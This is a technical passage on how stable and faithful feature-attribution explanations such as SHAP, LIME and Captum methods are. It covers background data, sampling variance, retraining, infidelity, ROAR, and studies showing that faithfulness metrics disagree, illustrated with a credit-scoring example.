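A gap between SHAP and Captum is hard to interpret unless each library gives nearly the same answer when the analyst runs it twice. Four things can change an explanation:

| Source of change | What differs | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling in the explainer | Coalitions in KernelSHAP, artificial rows in LIME | Model, input and background data |
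| Background data | Rows that fill in absent features | Model and input |
| Small change to the input | The applicant's record | Model |
| Retraining | The model's weights | Input and, usually, training data |

If debt drops from first place to third because of random sampling or new background rows, the explainer caused the change, since the bank's model and the applicant are the same. After a change to the input or the model, a different explanation may be correct. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) similarly separates changes to the input, the model and the settings, and describes LIME as unstable by design because every call draws new artificial rows.

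Deliberately changing the background data, such as by comparing the applicant with approved applicants only, changes what the SHAP values measure. When two backgrounds are random samples of the same training data, their SHAP values are meant to measure the same thing, so differences between them are a kind of sampling error.

Some methods are deterministic, including integrated gradients with a fixed baseline, an EBM's own contributions, and KernelSHAP when it uses every coalition and a fixed background. Getting the same result from a second run is therefore no evidence in their favour.

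### Measuring the change between two runs

The simplest measure is the Euclidean distance between two attributions φ and φ′ of the same prediction:

$$D(\phi,\phi')=\sqrt{\sum_i(\phi_i-\phi'_i)^2}$$

*Top-k Jaccard distance* ignores the numbers and compares the two sets of top-k features, *T* and *T′*:

$$1-\frac{|T\cap T'|}{|T\cup T'|}$$

For the top three, it can only be 0, 0.5, 0.8 or 1, depending on whether zero, one, two or three features differ.

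*Rank-biased overlap* (RBO) also takes account of order, and it gives more weight to the top of the list. If $a_j$ is the share of features that the two lists have in common among their first *j*, then

$$\mathrm{RBO}=p^d+(1-p)\sum_{j=1}^{d}a_j\,p^{j-1}$$

A smaller *p* puts more weight on the first few places. Hwang and colleagues set *p* to 1 − 1/*d* and report 1 − RBO, so 0 means identical rankings.

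These measures can disagree sharply when several features have nearly equal attributions:

| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | 0.081 | 0.078 |
| History | 0.080 | 0.079 |
| Income | 0.079 | 0.080 |
| Tenure | 0.078 | 0.081 |

No attribution changes by more than 0.003, and the Euclidean distance is only 0.0045. Yet the ranking is completely reversed. Tenure replaces debt in the top three, which gives a Jaccard distance of 0.5, and 1 − RBO is 0.48, the highest possible value with four features. If debt instead fell from 0.40 to 0.30 and the other three attributions stayed below 0.10, the Euclidean distance would be 22 times as large, but debt would still rank first.

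### SHAP with 100 background rows

Hwang and colleagues measured how often this happens. They trained five types of model (decision tree, random forest, XGBoost, a standard neural network and FT-Transformer, a transformer for tabular data) on four datasets. They then kept each trained model fixed and ran KernelSHAP five times on every test input, with a new background of 100 rows each time, which gave ten pairs of runs to compare. The table shows the results for FT-Transformer with randomly chosen background rows.

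| Dataset | Rows | Features | Pairs with a different top feature | Pairs with a different top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 4.4% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 5.9% | 30% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | Not reported | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 42.9% | 49% |

On Give Me Some Credit, where the task is to predict serious late payment within two years, the leading feature changed across the five runs for 67.7% of the 9,000 test applicants. CTE ("compress then explain"), which picks background rows that together resemble the training data, reduced the share of pairs with different leading features from 42.9% to 32.0%.

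Euclidean distance signalled no problem. To decide how large a distance counts as disagreement, the researchers simulated random explanations. For rankings, the random variations of a shared order that set their threshold come from the Mallows model, which makes a variation less likely the more pairs of features it reverses:

$$P(\text{ranking})\propto q^{\,\text{number of reversed pairs}}$$

They tried *q* = 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, with 20,000 simulated pairs for each. For Euclidean distance, they simulated dividing a total attribution *T* at random among the features, with feature *i* receiving a share $s_i$ on average. The expected squared distance between two such explanations is

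$$2T^2\cdot\frac{1-\sum_i s_i^2}{1+\kappa}$$

where a larger κ means less random variation. Across all datasets and models, the share of pairs above the Euclidean threshold rounded to 0%.

But the thresholds are not equally strict. With ten features and the researchers' settings, the formula gives a lowest Euclidean threshold of about 0.125. On Give Me Some Credit, explanations from random backgrounds were on average no more than 0.010 away from those that used all the training data, so a distance of 0.125 was hardly possible. The Jaccard threshold is below 0.5, so replacing a single feature in the top three counts as disagreement. Part of the contrast between the two measures therefore comes from the thresholds. The 42.9% figure doesn't depend on any threshold, because it is just how often the leading feature differed.

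The researchers caution that their random seeds did not control coalition sampling, so their results generally combine its effect with that of the choice of background rows. On Give Me Some Credit, this should hardly matter, since their limit of 1,024 coalitions covers every coalition of ten features. The 42.9% is then the effect of the background rows alone. German Credit has 65,536 possible coalitions, so KernelSHAP had to sample them. Even when every run used all 790 training rows as background, the top three differed in roughly 9% to 13% of pairs for the two neural networks, presumably because of coalition sampling. The corresponding figure for Diabetes, which needed no coalition sampling, was zero.

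In the Give Me Some Credit dataset, 6.7% of applicants were seriously late with payments, and many features had small average attributions. Hwang and colleagues suggest that small gaps between the features' attributions explain the reordering, as in the four-feature example, but they did not measure those gaps for individual applicants.

A confident prediction can have an unstable explanation. The transformer gave one German Credit applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk. Over five runs, credit history's rank ranged from 3rd to 11th, and no feature reached the top three in more than three of the runs. This applicant is an extreme case. For the median applicant in that dataset, three features were in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

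SHAP's ten-feature limit adds to the instability when there are many features. In a test on heart-rhythm data with 278 features, the top three features differed in 78% to 84% of pairs of runs. Most of those differences involved a feature that one run ranked in its top three and the other had not selected at all.

### Why k-means backgrounds were steadier but further off

A common way to save time is to summarise the training data with k-means, which groups similar rows into clusters and represents each cluster by its average. With 100 of these averages as background, SHAP's results barely changed between runs, but they were further from the results with the full training data than those with random rows were. On Give Me Some Credit, the mean Euclidean distance from the full-data results was 0.026 to 0.051 with k-means, depending on the model, and 0.006 to 0.010 with random rows.

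The decision tree gives the clearest comparison because some of the neural networks gave slightly different outputs in the reference runs. For the tree, the top three features differed from the reference in 89% of comparisons with k-means and 6% with random rows.

A model's prediction for an average applicant need not equal its average prediction. For example, a model might predict 1 (default) for anyone with three or more missed payments and 0 for everyone else. In a cluster of ten applicants, nine have missed no payments and one has missed ten, so the average prediction is 0.1. K-means replaces all ten with an artificial applicant who has missed one payment, for whom the model predicts 0. Because k-means finds nearly the same clusters each time, it repeats nearly the same error. Random rows give answers that vary around 0.1 from run to run.

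Hwang and colleagues note that the k-means background also defines a different value function, so its results can be correct for that function. But an analyst who wants to compare the applicant with the bank's actual customers still gets the wrong ranking.

### What a larger background can fix

In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested backgrounds of 100 to 1,000 rows on a neural network that predicts deaths in intensive care. They used DeepExplainer, which does not sample coalitions, so only the background varied between runs. For each size, they repeated the calculation 100 times on 13,476 patients. Going from 100 rows to 1,000 reduced the variance of the attributions by a factor of 5 to 23, depending on the feature, compared with the factor of 10 expected from sampling theory.

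The order of the features stabilized more slowly. Yuan and colleagues ranked the features by their total absolute attribution over all patients and compared the rankings with BLEU, a score from machine translation. Their version reflects how many adjacent pairs of features two rankings share, and 1 is a perfect match. The score rose from 0.432 with 100 rows to 0.644 with 1,000. Rankings were more stable at the top and bottom than in the middle.

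The order of two features can remain unstable even with many background rows if the gap between their attributions is small. Suppose debt's attribution with the full training data is 0.002 higher than history's, and with 100 background rows the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.01 across runs. If the variation is roughly normal, history will rank above debt in 42% of runs. Using 1,600 rows cuts the standard deviation to 0.0025, but history still ranks higher in 21% of runs. Getting that below 5% would take about 6,800 rows. If the two attributions are exactly equal, no number of rows will settle the order, and reporting a tie is more accurate.

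Hwang and colleagues saw a similar pattern on Give Me Some Credit with the transformer. The share of pairs with a different top three fell from 49% with 100 background rows to 19% with 1,600. KernelSHAP's running time grows in proportion to the number of rows, and one run on this dataset with 100 rows took about 24 hours on a data-centre graphics processor. That run explained decisions for 9,000 applicants, so a larger background is much more practical for a bank that needs to explain a single decision.

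### LIME's variation between runs

In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one prediction from a random forest trained on breast cancer data. Each run drew 1,000 artificial rows, fewer than the lime package's default, and reported five of the 30 features. Only three features appeared consistently. In a separate set of 20 runs, the top feature differed in 39% of pairs of runs, although the same two features always took the top two places.

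Their remedy is to test whether LIME has drawn enough rows. LIME can choose features one at a time, each time adding the feature that correlates best with the part of the output not yet explained. If the two best candidates have correlations $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ after *n* rows, S-LIME accepts the first only when

$$\hat c_1-\hat c_2>Z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat\sigma^2$ estimates the variance of the difference for a single row, and $Z_\alpha$ sets the confidence level. If the gap is only half the required size, S-LIME draws four times as many rows and starts again.

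With a limit of 10,000 rows, S-LIME's first four features for the breast cancer prediction became completely stable. The fifth still varied because two features had nearly equal effects. Without a limit, two features with exactly equal effects would keep the procedure running forever. On a network that predicts sepsis from 600 inputs, ordinary LIME's top-k sets had an average Jaccard similarity (1 minus the distance) of 0.17 to 0.37. S-LIME raised this to between 0.78 and 1, using up to 100,000 rows.

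A bank can measure how much LIME's explanations vary between runs with two indices from *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020). The *Variables Stability Index* (VSI) is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common. The *Coefficients Stability Index* (CSI) measures how often the 95% confidence intervals around the coefficients overlap between two runs. Both range from 0 to 100. The paper applies them to a credit model with 20 features, using ten LIME runs that each selected seven features. The calculation took about ten seconds on a laptop, and the indices distinguished a stable choice of settings from an unstable one.

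Choosing seven of 20 features at random would give a VSI of 35, not 0. A high CSI doesn't prove that the coefficients are precise, because the confidence intervals get wider when LIME draws fewer rows. If the intervals are accurate, two of them overlap about 99% of the time, however few rows LIME draws.

Making explanations more stable can also make them less accurate. In *OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020), widening LIME's kernel on a simple curved function made the coefficients more stable but the straight-line fit worse. OptiLIME therefore lets the user set a minimum quality of fit, such as an R² of 0.9, and looks for the widest kernel that meets it.

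Sampling more rows doesn't help if LIME samples from the wrong region. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, generated data in which three features divided the inputs into six regions, and different features determined the outcome in each region. They ran LIME 100 times on one point per region. In several regions, it mostly picked the three dividing features and missed the ones that mattered in that region. For one point, sampling ten times closer to the input recovered the right features. The models were a random forest and boosted trees trained on the data, so the right features here are those used to generate the data, and they only approximately match what the models learned.

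### Small changes to the input

If the bank corrects an applicant's income by one dollar, the explanation should hardly change. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure this with a *local Lipschitz estimate*, the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input:

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

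For categorical data, where tiny changes make no sense, they search only among real test rows close to *x*. *Maximum sensitivity*, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leaves out the division:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|$$

The difference matters for networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The gradient of one such unit is 0 at −0.001 and 1 at 0.001. The Lipschitz ratio between these points is 500 and grows without limit as both points approach 0, while maximum sensitivity stays at 1. Both gradients are correct, so neither score is evidence of an error in the explanation.

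Random sampling can also distort the Lipschitz estimate. If two LIME runs on the same input differ by 0.01, a rerun with the input moved by 0.001 would give a ratio of about 10 even for a flat model. Measuring the variation on the unchanged input first shows how much of the score is noise. Both scores also depend on the units of the attributions, so comparing the sensitivity of LIME's coefficients and SHAP's values requires a common scale.

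Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that small changes to an input can greatly change its explanation. In one case, an image network gave a photograph of a bull mastiff a probability of 0.7308, and 0.7307 after a change nearly invisible to people, but the gradient maps for the two images looked very different. LIME and other methods that alter the input were less stable than gradient methods. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. A developer looking for bugs may want to see every quirk of the model, while someone trying to learn about the world needs the features the model uses consistently.

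The model's predictions may also change abruptly when the input changes slightly. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) prove in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* that smoother models guarantee more robust explanations from several methods, including SHAP. An explanation that changes sharply between similar inputs may therefore accurately reflect the model's behavior.

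High stability doesn't imply accuracy either. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) tested LIME and SHAP on logistic regression and naive Bayes, where the correct attributions can be read from the model. SHAP had the best local Lipschitz scores, while LIME was the least robust method but the most accurate.

Yeh and colleagues give the extreme example of an explainer that returns the same attributions for every input. If it always gives debt 0.30 and history 0.12, its maximum sensitivity is zero, its top features never change and repeated runs agree. It is also useless, because it would give the same attributions for any model. A stability score is therefore only informative alongside a measure of faithfulness.

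Moderate smoothing can make explanations less sensitive to small changes in the input and more faithful to the model. Yeh and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits by averaging gradients over noisy copies of each image. Maximum sensitivity fell from 0.86 to 0.23. *Infidelity*, the squared error when the explanation is used to predict how the output changes with the input, fell from 4.12 to 1.84.

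### Retrained models

When the bank retrains its model with a new random seed, the explanation for the same applicant can change because the new model uses the features differently. Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally changed SHAP's results more than a new background did on the two small datasets, and less on the two large ones.

The stability of SHAP rankings also depends on the type of model. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared overall SHAP rankings of 47 features across 190 pairs of retrained models. Two tree ensembles had average Jaccard similarities of 0.80 and 0.76 for their top five features, while a neural network had 0.38. Over all 47 features, a linear model was the most stable, and the tree ensembles were less stable because their many unimportant features changed places.

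Rankings can also change because the analyst explains different inputs. Caraker and colleagues found that 37% of feature pairs had an unstable order when both the model and the test data varied, compared with 23% when the test data stayed fixed.

In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) tested Captum by fine-tuning a speech network nine times for each task and explaining the same recordings with gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and feature ablation. The nine versions agreed on almost every prediction, but their explanations agreed much less, as measured by the overlap between the 20% of input elements with the highest attributions. Integrated gradients was generally the most consistent method, but its overlap stayed below 50% for most tasks. LIME's overlap was barely above the level for shuffled attributions.

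This is weaker evidence about LIME than it looks. Shen and colleagues divided the sound into 10-millisecond segments, so a three-second recording has 300 features. With that many features, LIME's sampling may account for much of the disagreement. Running LIME twice on one of the nine networks would separately measure the disagreement due to sampling.

Agreement was much higher when LIME and feature ablation removed whole words and the task was to recognise a spoken command. Such commands depend on a few specific words, so the networks have few other parts of the recording to rely on. A speaker's identity can be heard throughout a recording, so two equally accurate networks could rely on different moments, and accurate explanations of them would then differ.

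## Tests of faithfulness and why they disagree

A stable explanation can still be wrong about the model. To check whether debt drove a prediction, an analyst can change the applicant's record, rerun the model and compare the result with what the explanation implies. Researchers have proposed many such tests, and different tests often favour different explanations of the same prediction.

### The main tests

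| Test | Procedure | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Change the input in many ways, predict each change in output from the attribution, and average the squared errors | Low |
| Comprehensiveness | Remove the top-k features and record how far the output falls | High |
| Sufficiency | Keep only the top-k features and record how far the output falls | Low |
| Deletion curve | Remove features one after another, largest attribution first, and plot the output | Fast fall, so a small area under the curve |
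| Insertion curve | Start with every feature removed, restore them in the same order, and plot the output | Fast rise, so a large area under the curve |
| Remove-and-retrain | Remove the top features from every row of the data, train a new model, and record how far its accuracy falls | High |

For tabular data, removing a feature usually means replacing it with a baseline value, so the analyst has to make some of the same choices for the test as for the explanation.

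Jay DeYoung and colleagues introduced comprehensiveness and sufficiency in 2020 for text, where removing a feature means deleting a word. If *R* is the set of top-k features, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x\text{ without }R),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(x\text{ with only }R)$$

The bank's two-feature model gave 0.62 with both features known, 0.30 with only debt and 0.25 with only history. An explanation that names debt as the top feature has a comprehensiveness of 0.62 − 0.25 = 0.37 and a sufficiency of 0.62 − 0.30 = 0.32. Naming history instead swaps the two numbers, so debt does better on both tests, since higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better.

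Comprehensiveness can miss a feature when another feature alone would produce the same prediction, and sufficiency can miss a feature that affects the prediction only in combination with another. Suppose a model predicts default if debt is high *or* history is short, and the applicant has both. Removing debt doesn't change the prediction, so its comprehensiveness is 0, but debt alone is enough for the prediction, so its sufficiency is perfect. If the model requires high debt *and* a short history, debt has perfect comprehensiveness and the worst possible sufficiency. Longer lists of features also have an advantage, since a list of every feature is always sufficient, so analysts should compare lists of the same length.

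Deletion and insertion curves cover every length. With debt first, the deletion curve for the bank's applicant goes from 0.62 to 0.25 to 0.20. With history first, it goes from 0.62 to 0.30 to 0.20. A common summary is the *area over the perturbation curve* (AOPC), where $x^{(k)}$ is the input after *k* removals:

$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left(f(x)-f(x^{(k)})\right)$$

For *L* = 2, this is 0.263 with debt first and 0.247 with history first, and higher is better.

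The main weakness of deletion curves is that they depend only on how the attributions rank the features. Attributions of 0.235 and 0.185 get the same score as 0.41 and 0.01. Insertion curves share this weakness, and they also start from an input with every feature removed, where the model's output may mean very little.

Faithfulness tests can also mislead when they ignore the sign of an attribution. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) notes that such tests usually rank features by absolute size. If high income greatly lowered an applicant's predicted risk, the tester removes income early and the predicted risk rises. The deletion curve then looks bad even though the explanation was right about income.

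*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) uses a gentler test, *prediction gap on important features* (PGI), which adds random noise to the top features and averages the absolute change in the predicted probability. A companion score, PGU, does the same for the remaining features, and a low PGU is better. Small noise is a poor test for a random forest, because it may not push an important feature across any of the forest's thresholds.

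### Infidelity on the product model

Infidelity uses the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. Yeh and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(\sum_i I_i\phi_i-\left(f(x)-f(x-I)\right)\right)^2\right]$$

Here *I* is the amount subtracted from each feature, and the tester chooses which amounts to try. The sum is the fall in output that the attribution predicts, and the bracket after it is the actual fall.

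In the earlier example of $f=x_1x_2$ at (2, 3), we can remove a feature by setting it to zero. The gradient is (3, 2) per unit of input. The Shapley values from a zero baseline are (3, 3), which cover each feature's whole change from zero. Dividing them by those changes, 2 and 3, gives (1.5, 1) per unit.

| Removed | Actual fall | Fall predicted by gradient | Fall predicted by Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
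| $x_1$ | 6 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 1.5 × 2 = 3 |
| $x_2$ | 6 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Both | 6 | 6 + 6 = 12 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| **Mean squared error, single features only** | | **0** | **9** |
| **Mean squared error, all three removals** | | **12** | **6** |

If the test removes only one feature at a time, the gradient scores perfectly. If it also removes both features together and weights the three cases equally, the Shapley values score better, as they do whenever joint removals make up more than a fifth of the tests. The gradient counts the full product once for each feature, so it overstates the effect of removing both, while the Shapley values split the product between the features and so understate the effect of removing either one alone.

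Scores of (2, 1.33) per unit would do better than either list on the three removals, with an error of 4. All three lists are in the same proportion, so the disagreement in this example is only about overall size. Captum's infidelity function has a `normalize` option that multiplies each attribution's predictions by the best-fitting constant. With it, the gradient and the Shapley values tie in both tests, with errors of 0 in one and 4 in the other. The option is useful for comparing proportions, but it also hides the error when all of an explanation's numbers are twice as large as they should be.

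The unit conversion is easy to miss when the explanations come from different libraries. If the analyst puts the raw Shapley values (3, 3) into the formula without dividing, the Shapley error becomes 4.5 for single removals and 30 for all three. The gradient then appears to have the lower error on both tests.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and score raw gradients as if they had been multiplied by the input. Captum has a helper function that computes *I* from the altered inputs. According to Captum's *Metrics* page, this helper needs one setting for attributions that include multiplication by the input, such as SHAP values, and another for rates of change, such as raw gradients. The first setting, which is the default in Captum's code, divides each change by the feature's distance from the baseline, so a removed feature counts as 1 and an unchanged one as 0. With this setting,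 the raw gradient's error for single removals is 12.5 instead of 0, and the Shapley values have a lower error of 9.

XAI-Units, a package with its own helper for Captum's metrics, has the opposite default. Captum's helper also assumes a zero baseline unless the user passes another one. A SHAP value averaged over many background rows has no single distance to divide by, so the simplest solution is to keep the raw value and code each feature as removed (1) or kept (0). The tester then averages the model's output over the same background rows.

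Yeh and colleagues prove that several familiar attributions each have the lowest possible infidelity for some set of changes, once they are in matching units:

| Changes to the input | Attribution with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| A tiny change to one feature at a time | Gradient |
| Removal of one feature at a time | Feature ablation |
| Removal of random sets of features, with Shapley weights | Shapley values |
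| Removal of all features at once | Any attribution that satisfies completeness |

The last row is the least demanding test, since any division of the total passes it. The other rows show that the choice of changes can determine in advance which method scores best. If an analyst compares SHAP with LIME by removing features with Shapley weights, SHAP will score better, apart from sampling error. That result would confirm that SHAP did its calculation properly, but not that it gives the better explanation for a user who wants to know the effect of one small change.

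### Unrealistic inputs and the dispute over retraining

Most of these tests run the model on inputs unlike any in its training data. If a tester sets an applicant's income to zero but leaves a large mortgage in place, the model's output may change because income mattered or because the record makes no sense, and it is hard to tell which. Comparing SHAP with LIME doesn't necessarily cancel out this problem, since the two may highlight different features and so lead the tester to alter the record in different ways.

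The replacement value matters even when the altered input looks normal. In the product model, setting either feature to 0 lowers the output by 6, but setting it to 1 lowers the output by 3 for $x_1$ and by 4 for $x_2$. A test that uses one baseline is therefore a poor way to judge an explanation that used another. Sarpong and Commey also list adversarial manipulation among the known failures of attribution methods, since someone can build a model that makes these methods give misleading explanations while its predictions stay almost the same.

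How much unrealistic inputs matter depends on what the explanation is meant to describe. Interventional SHAP values are averages over records that mix feature values from different applicants, so the model's strange outputs on those records are part of what they measure. But if a bank wants to understand how the model behaves on real applicants, those outputs distort the explanation.

One possible remedy is to replace removed features with plausible values estimated from the remaining features. When features are correlated, however, this can make a feature the model relies on look unimportant. In the copied-feature model, $f=x_1$ and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. If the tester removes $x_1$ and estimates it from $x_2$, the estimate is exact and the output doesn't change, even though $x_1$ is the only feature the model uses.

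Retraining is the other remedy. Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed it in 2019 under the name *remove and retrain* (ROAR). The steps are:

1. Explain the original model's prediction for every row of the training data.
2. Replace the top-ranked features in each row with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new model of the same design on the altered data.
4. Compare its accuracy with the original model's, and repeat with more features removed.

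The argument for retraining is that the new model has seen altered rows in training, so they are no longer unlike the data it learned from. A fall in accuracy then shows that the removed features held information. In 2021 Giles Hooker, Lucas Mentch and Siyu Zhou made a related argument about permuting features. They argued that permutation forces a model to extrapolate, and that measuring a variable's importance requires at least one more model.

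The objection to ROAR is that the retrained model is not the one the bank wanted to explain. In the copied-feature example, an accurate explanation identifies $x_1$. After the tester removes $x_1$, the retrained model uses $x_2$ instead and loses no accuracy, so ROAR would give a correct explanation a bad score. ROAR is a better test of which features carry information about the outcome than of which features a particular model uses, a distinction similar to the one between "true to the data" and "true to the model".

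The pattern of removals can also reveal the decision. If the explanations rank debt first for applicants the original model rejects and history first for the others, the new model can learn the decision from which column is blank. Its accuracy may then stay high even though the removed features were important.

ROAR also takes a lot of computation. Comparing four explanation methods at five levels of removal, with three random seeds for each, takes 60 training runs. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) left ROAR out of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* because of this computation and because it produces one score for a whole method. It can't assess the explanation of a single applicant.

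Tests without retraining are the more direct way to compare libraries on one fixed model, as long as the analyst repeats them with more than one replacement value. ROAR is suited to finding which features a modeller could drop.

### Studies that tested the metrics

Tomsett and colleagues examined how consistent the metrics are. They trained one image network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and explained its predictions for all 10,000 test images. They compared gradient size, gradient × input, deep Taylor decomposition (which works backwards through the network) and DeepSHAP from the SHAP package. They also included an edge detector, which draws the outlines in a photograph without using the network.

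When the researchers plotted deletion curves by removing the most relevant pixels first, the best method depended on what replaced those pixels. Gradient × input came first when they used the dataset's average colour, and SHAP came first when they used random colours. They then removed the *least* relevant pixels first, which should barely change the output if the explanation is good. On this test, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition scored best, SHAP was third and gradient × input was last.

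An edge detector should not win a test of faithfulness to a network it does not use, and Tomsett and colleagues give two reasons why one did. First, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition give low scores to large blocks of one colour, and replacing these blocks with the average colour removes little that the network uses. Second, SHAP and gradient × input also produce negative values, so when the least relevant pixels were removed first, the test began with pixels that supposedly counted against the predicted class. Removing these should raise the network's confidence, but it was already over 99% on 59% of the images and could hardly rise further. On the 1,600 images with confidence of 80% or less, SHAP and gradient × input did better than a random order.

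The metrics also ranked the methods differently from one image to the next. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and 0 if the rankings are random. Values below 0.65 usually count as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 when the edge detector was excluded. Some of this variation may be real, because one method could be more faithful on photographs of frogs and another on photographs of ships. Even so, a bank could not use such a metric's average score to decide which explanation to trust for a particular applicant.

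Two deletion tests can give opposite results for the same method. For SHAP, the scores from removing the most relevant pixels first and from removing the least relevant first had a correlation of 0.77 across images. A high score is good in one test and bad in the other, so SHAP tended to do badly on one test for the images where it did well on the other. The likely cause is that the network loses confidence easily on some images whichever pixels are removed, so the score reflects the image more than the explanation.

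The study tests one network and removes one pixel at a time, and Tomsett and colleagues present it as proof that metrics *can* be unreliable, not that they always are. Removing an applicant's debt is also a much larger change than removing one of 1,024 pixels.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) used one synthetic and four public tabular datasets, with a linear model and a three-layer neural network for each. They explained the models with Captum's versions of DeepSHAP, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, each with four baselines, and added random explanations as a floor. They ranked all the explanations by three metrics: PGI, the area under an ablation curve (a deletion curve that tracks the model's performance over many rows), and *bottleneck distance*, which compares the overall shape of one method's explanations with the shapes of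 the others.

In their most informative experiment, the correct ranking of the explanation sets was known in advance. They took explanations read directly from a logistic regression and shuffled them among a growing share of the rows. Each increase made the set less faithful, so a sound metric should have worsened steadily. Only the ablation curve did. Bottleneck distance barely changed until they had shuffled half the rows, and PGI did not move consistently in either direction.

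On the public datasets, the three metrics' rankings had little in common. PGI's ranking depended heavily on its settings. For integrated gradients on a spam-detection network, the baseline that scored best on PGI was a sample from the opposite class when up to 11 features were perturbed, a sample of training rows for 12 to 41 features, and the median for 42 or more. At one setting, random explanations scored better on PGI than those with the median baseline. Drawing replacement values from the data instead of adding random noise also changed the order.

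When the researchers removed a categorical variable's one-hot columns separately, the model's performance sometimes rose as more features were removed. Treating each variable as one unit brought the ablation curves closer to the steady decline the researchers expected.

These results are strong evidence against relying on PGI at a single setting. They are weaker evidence that faithfulness metrics disagree in general, because one of the three metrics, bottleneck distance, measures similarity to the other explanations rather than faithfulness. Barr and colleagues point out that it will probably select a bad explanation if most of the candidates are bad. The answers they treat as correct for linear models also assume a baseline of zero, because they multiply each coefficient by the feature's value. An explanation correctly calculated from the median would not match those answers unless the median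 is zero.

A metric that fails to rank faithful explanations above random ones is faulty whatever the user's purpose, so this comparison is a useful minimum test. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) used it to compare metrics for language models in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, scoring each metric by how often it ranked the faithful explanation higher.

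### Three explanations that each win one test

Even without noise or unrealistic inputs, the tests can contradict each other. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved this with a small example. The model has four yes-or-no features, all present, and a score of 20. Removing one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. Some pairs of features matter here too:

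| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 |

Three explanations compete, and each names its two largest attributions as the main reasons. Infidelity uses single removals only.

| Attribution | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
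| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The attribution in the top row exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, so its infidelity is zero. Yet it has the worst sufficiency, because features 1 and 2 alone give a score of only 1. Removing features 3 and 4 leaves only features 1 and 2, so the bottom row has the best comprehensiveness. Any two of the three tests rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders.

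The model is well behaved, since its score never falls when a feature is added and dividing every score by 20 gives ordinary probabilities. But a single constructed example proves only that reversals are possible. Finding out how often they occur on trained models takes experiments such as the one by Barr and colleagues.

Shanklin and colleagues explain the reversals with a general formula for faithfulness tests:

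$$\mathrm{Faith}(e)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\left[\ell(\omega)\right]$$

Here *e* is the explanation. The distribution ν determines which altered inputs ω to compare with the original, the rule ℓ scores the model's response to each one, and 𝒜 combines the scores. They show that eight published tests fit this formula without any change in how those tests rank explanations. Five of them show the range:

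| Test | Altered inputs (ν) | Favourable response (ℓ) | Combination (𝒜) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Any changes the tester selects | Actual change close to the predicted change | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | Larger falls for sets with larger total attributions | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Top features removed | Large fall | One comparison |
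| AOPC | Top features removed, at several list lengths | Large fall | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Everything except the top features removed | Small fall | One comparison |

Comprehensiveness and AOPC differ only in the altered inputs. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency differ in both the inputs and the favourable response.

Tests of faithfulness could disagree because researchers have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, because they share one idea but fill in its details differently, or because they measure the same quantity with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues argue for the second cause. All eight tests check an explanation against the model's outputs, so they share a standard of accuracy, but they define different quantities.

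They also argue, without relying on the formula, that an attribution is a list of numbers with no stated claim attached. A user can read it as a set of predicted changes, as a ranking or as a way to select the top few features. It can't be accurate or inaccurate until someone chooses a reading. The practical task is then to justify a test for a particular use, as they do for the notices that US lenders send to rejected applicants.

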